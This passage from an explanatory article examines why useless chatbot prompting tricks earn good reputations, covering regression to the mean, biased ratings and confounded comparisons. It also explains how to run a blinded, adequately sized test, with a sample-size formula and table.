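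None of these experiments tested a shared prompt. A direct test would show people two ordinary answers and tell them that one, chosen at random, came from a famous prompt. Until someone runs one, the size of the effect for prompts is a guess. Robin Welsch, who worked on both the word-puzzle and the letter experiments, considers the effect a general problem for programs that promise to help their users. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article about the letter experiment, warns that the placebo effect may exaggerate or hide subtle differences between versions of a language model. Differences between two wordings of a prompt are often even subtler.

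### How a useless trick gets good reviews

An ineffective trick can gain a good reputation even if nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to some kind of request are satisfactory, and adding a new phrase has no effect. If a thousand people each get a bad answer, add the phrase and try once more, about 600 of them will get a satisfactory answer. Those people have seen a real improvement, but about as many would have seen one if everybody had sent the old prompt again.

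This is an example of regression to the mean. People look for help when a result is worse than usual, and the next result tends to be closer to the average whatever they do. If a thousand people instead tried the phrase just after a good answer, about 400 would get a worse one. Hardly anyone does this, because people satisfied with an answer have no reason to look for a trick.

People who see an improvement are also the most likely to post about it. If 5% of the 600 write a recommendation and 1% of the other 400 write a complaint, readers will find 30 recommendations and 4 complaints. These posting rates are invented, but Li and colleagues describe the same imbalance on Xiaohongshu, where a startlingly accurate reading makes a better post than a dull or mistaken one. As a trick spreads across forums, newsletters and social media accounts, people are probably less likely to repeat the complaints.

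Some people will test the phrase further before recommending it. If all thousand people use it on three requests, about 216 will get satisfactory answers to all three (0.6³ = 0.216). They will feel they have solid evidence, without seeing the results the other 784 people got.

The example assumes that every request has the same 60% chance of success. In practice some requests are harder than others, and a bad answer suggests that the request was a hard one. Suppose that half of all requests succeed 90% of the time and the other half succeed 30% of the time, which still gives an average of 60%. Seven out of eight bad answers will then come from the hard requests, and the chance of success on a second try is

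(1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.3) = 0.375

The useless phrase now appears to help 375 people out of 1,000 instead of 600, which is still far more than it takes to make a phrase popular.

Users may not count the 400 failures against the phrase either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the feed controls didn't do what people expected, users often blamed themselves, even when the controls were random. Someone who has copied a prompt from an expert may similarly assume they used it wrongly.

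The same process can give a product an undeserved bad reputation. Once users had heard that ChatGPT was lazy in December, every short answer that month could seem to confirm it, even one they would not have remarked on in May.

### Biased comparisons and extra detail

Knowing which prompt produced an answer also biases users' ratings, which adds to this selection effect. The study of labelled advice can be used to estimate how large the bias might be. Suppose that quality ratings follow a bell curve and that 60% of answers are rated satisfactory. If a trick's reputation raised every rating by 0.26 standard deviations, as much as the human label did, about 70% would be rated satisfactory without any change in the text. A reputation could easily have a smaller effect, but many of the real effects that people claim for prompts are also smaller than 10 percentage points.

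People also tend to improve the request when they add the trick. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter, gets a bland one, and tries again with "You are a world-class recruiter. Write a one-page cover letter for a nursing job that mentions my five years in intensive care." The second letter will almost certainly be better, and the user may credit the recruiter persona, but most of the improvement probably comes from the added details about the job, length and experience. To test the persona fairly, the user would need to include those details in both prompts.

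Retrying in the same conversation causes a similar problem. The model's context then contains the failed answer and often a complaint about it, so the model can infer what the user doesn't want. If the next answer is better, a phrase added along with the complaint may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### How to run a fair test

A fair test removes these explanations one at a time. It starts with a collection of real tasks, because a phrase that helps with one cover letter may harm the next. The tester chooses the tasks and decides what counts as a satisfactory answer before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester can easily favour whatever the trick does well.

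Each task then needs at least three prompts: the plain request, the same request with the trick added, and the same request with a filler sentence about as long as the trick that shouldn't affect the quality, such as "I am writing this on a Tuesday afternoon." The filler, like the mock Latin in the framing experiments, shows how much of an effect comes from adding any text at all. A label such as "/human" also needs a fourth prompt, which replaces the label with the plain instruction it stands for.

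Every run should start in a new conversation with the same model, settings and custom instructions, and with memory turned off. The tester should run the prompts in a shuffled order over the same period, so that a product update doesn't affect one prompt more than the others. Running each prompt several times also shows how much its answers vary by chance.

Whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which prompt produced them. A helper or a short program can label the answers with random codes, shuffle them and hide which code belongs to which prompt until the scoring is finished. This doesn't always work, because judges can recognise a prompting trick that adds headings or a chatty opening. The tester can check by asking the judges to guess which answers came from the trick. If they guess much better than chance, their ratings may still reflect the trick's reputation.

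The number of answers matters as much as the procedure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a success rate of p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about this many independent answers per prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers:

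| Rise in satisfactory answers | Answers needed per prompt |
|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% to 70% | about 350 |
| 60% to 80% | about 80 |
| 60% to 90% | about 30 |

A test comparing a plain prompt, a trick and a filler would need about 4,400 answers to detect the 5-point rise. A person judging one answer per minute would take more than 70 hours to get through them.

The answers also need to come from many different tasks, because repeated runs of a few tasks are not independent. Using the same tasks for both prompts can reduce the work. If the plain prompt and the trick lead to different verdicts on only 20% of tasks, a paired test needs about 630 tasks, each answered once with each prompt.

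Few users will run tests on this scale. Most wouldn't have the patience to collect even 20 answers per prompt, and with that many, a tester could reliably detect a rise from a 60% success rate only if the trick raised it to about 94%. A test that size can show whether an instruction gets rid of emojis, but not whether a phrase makes a model's advice slightly better.
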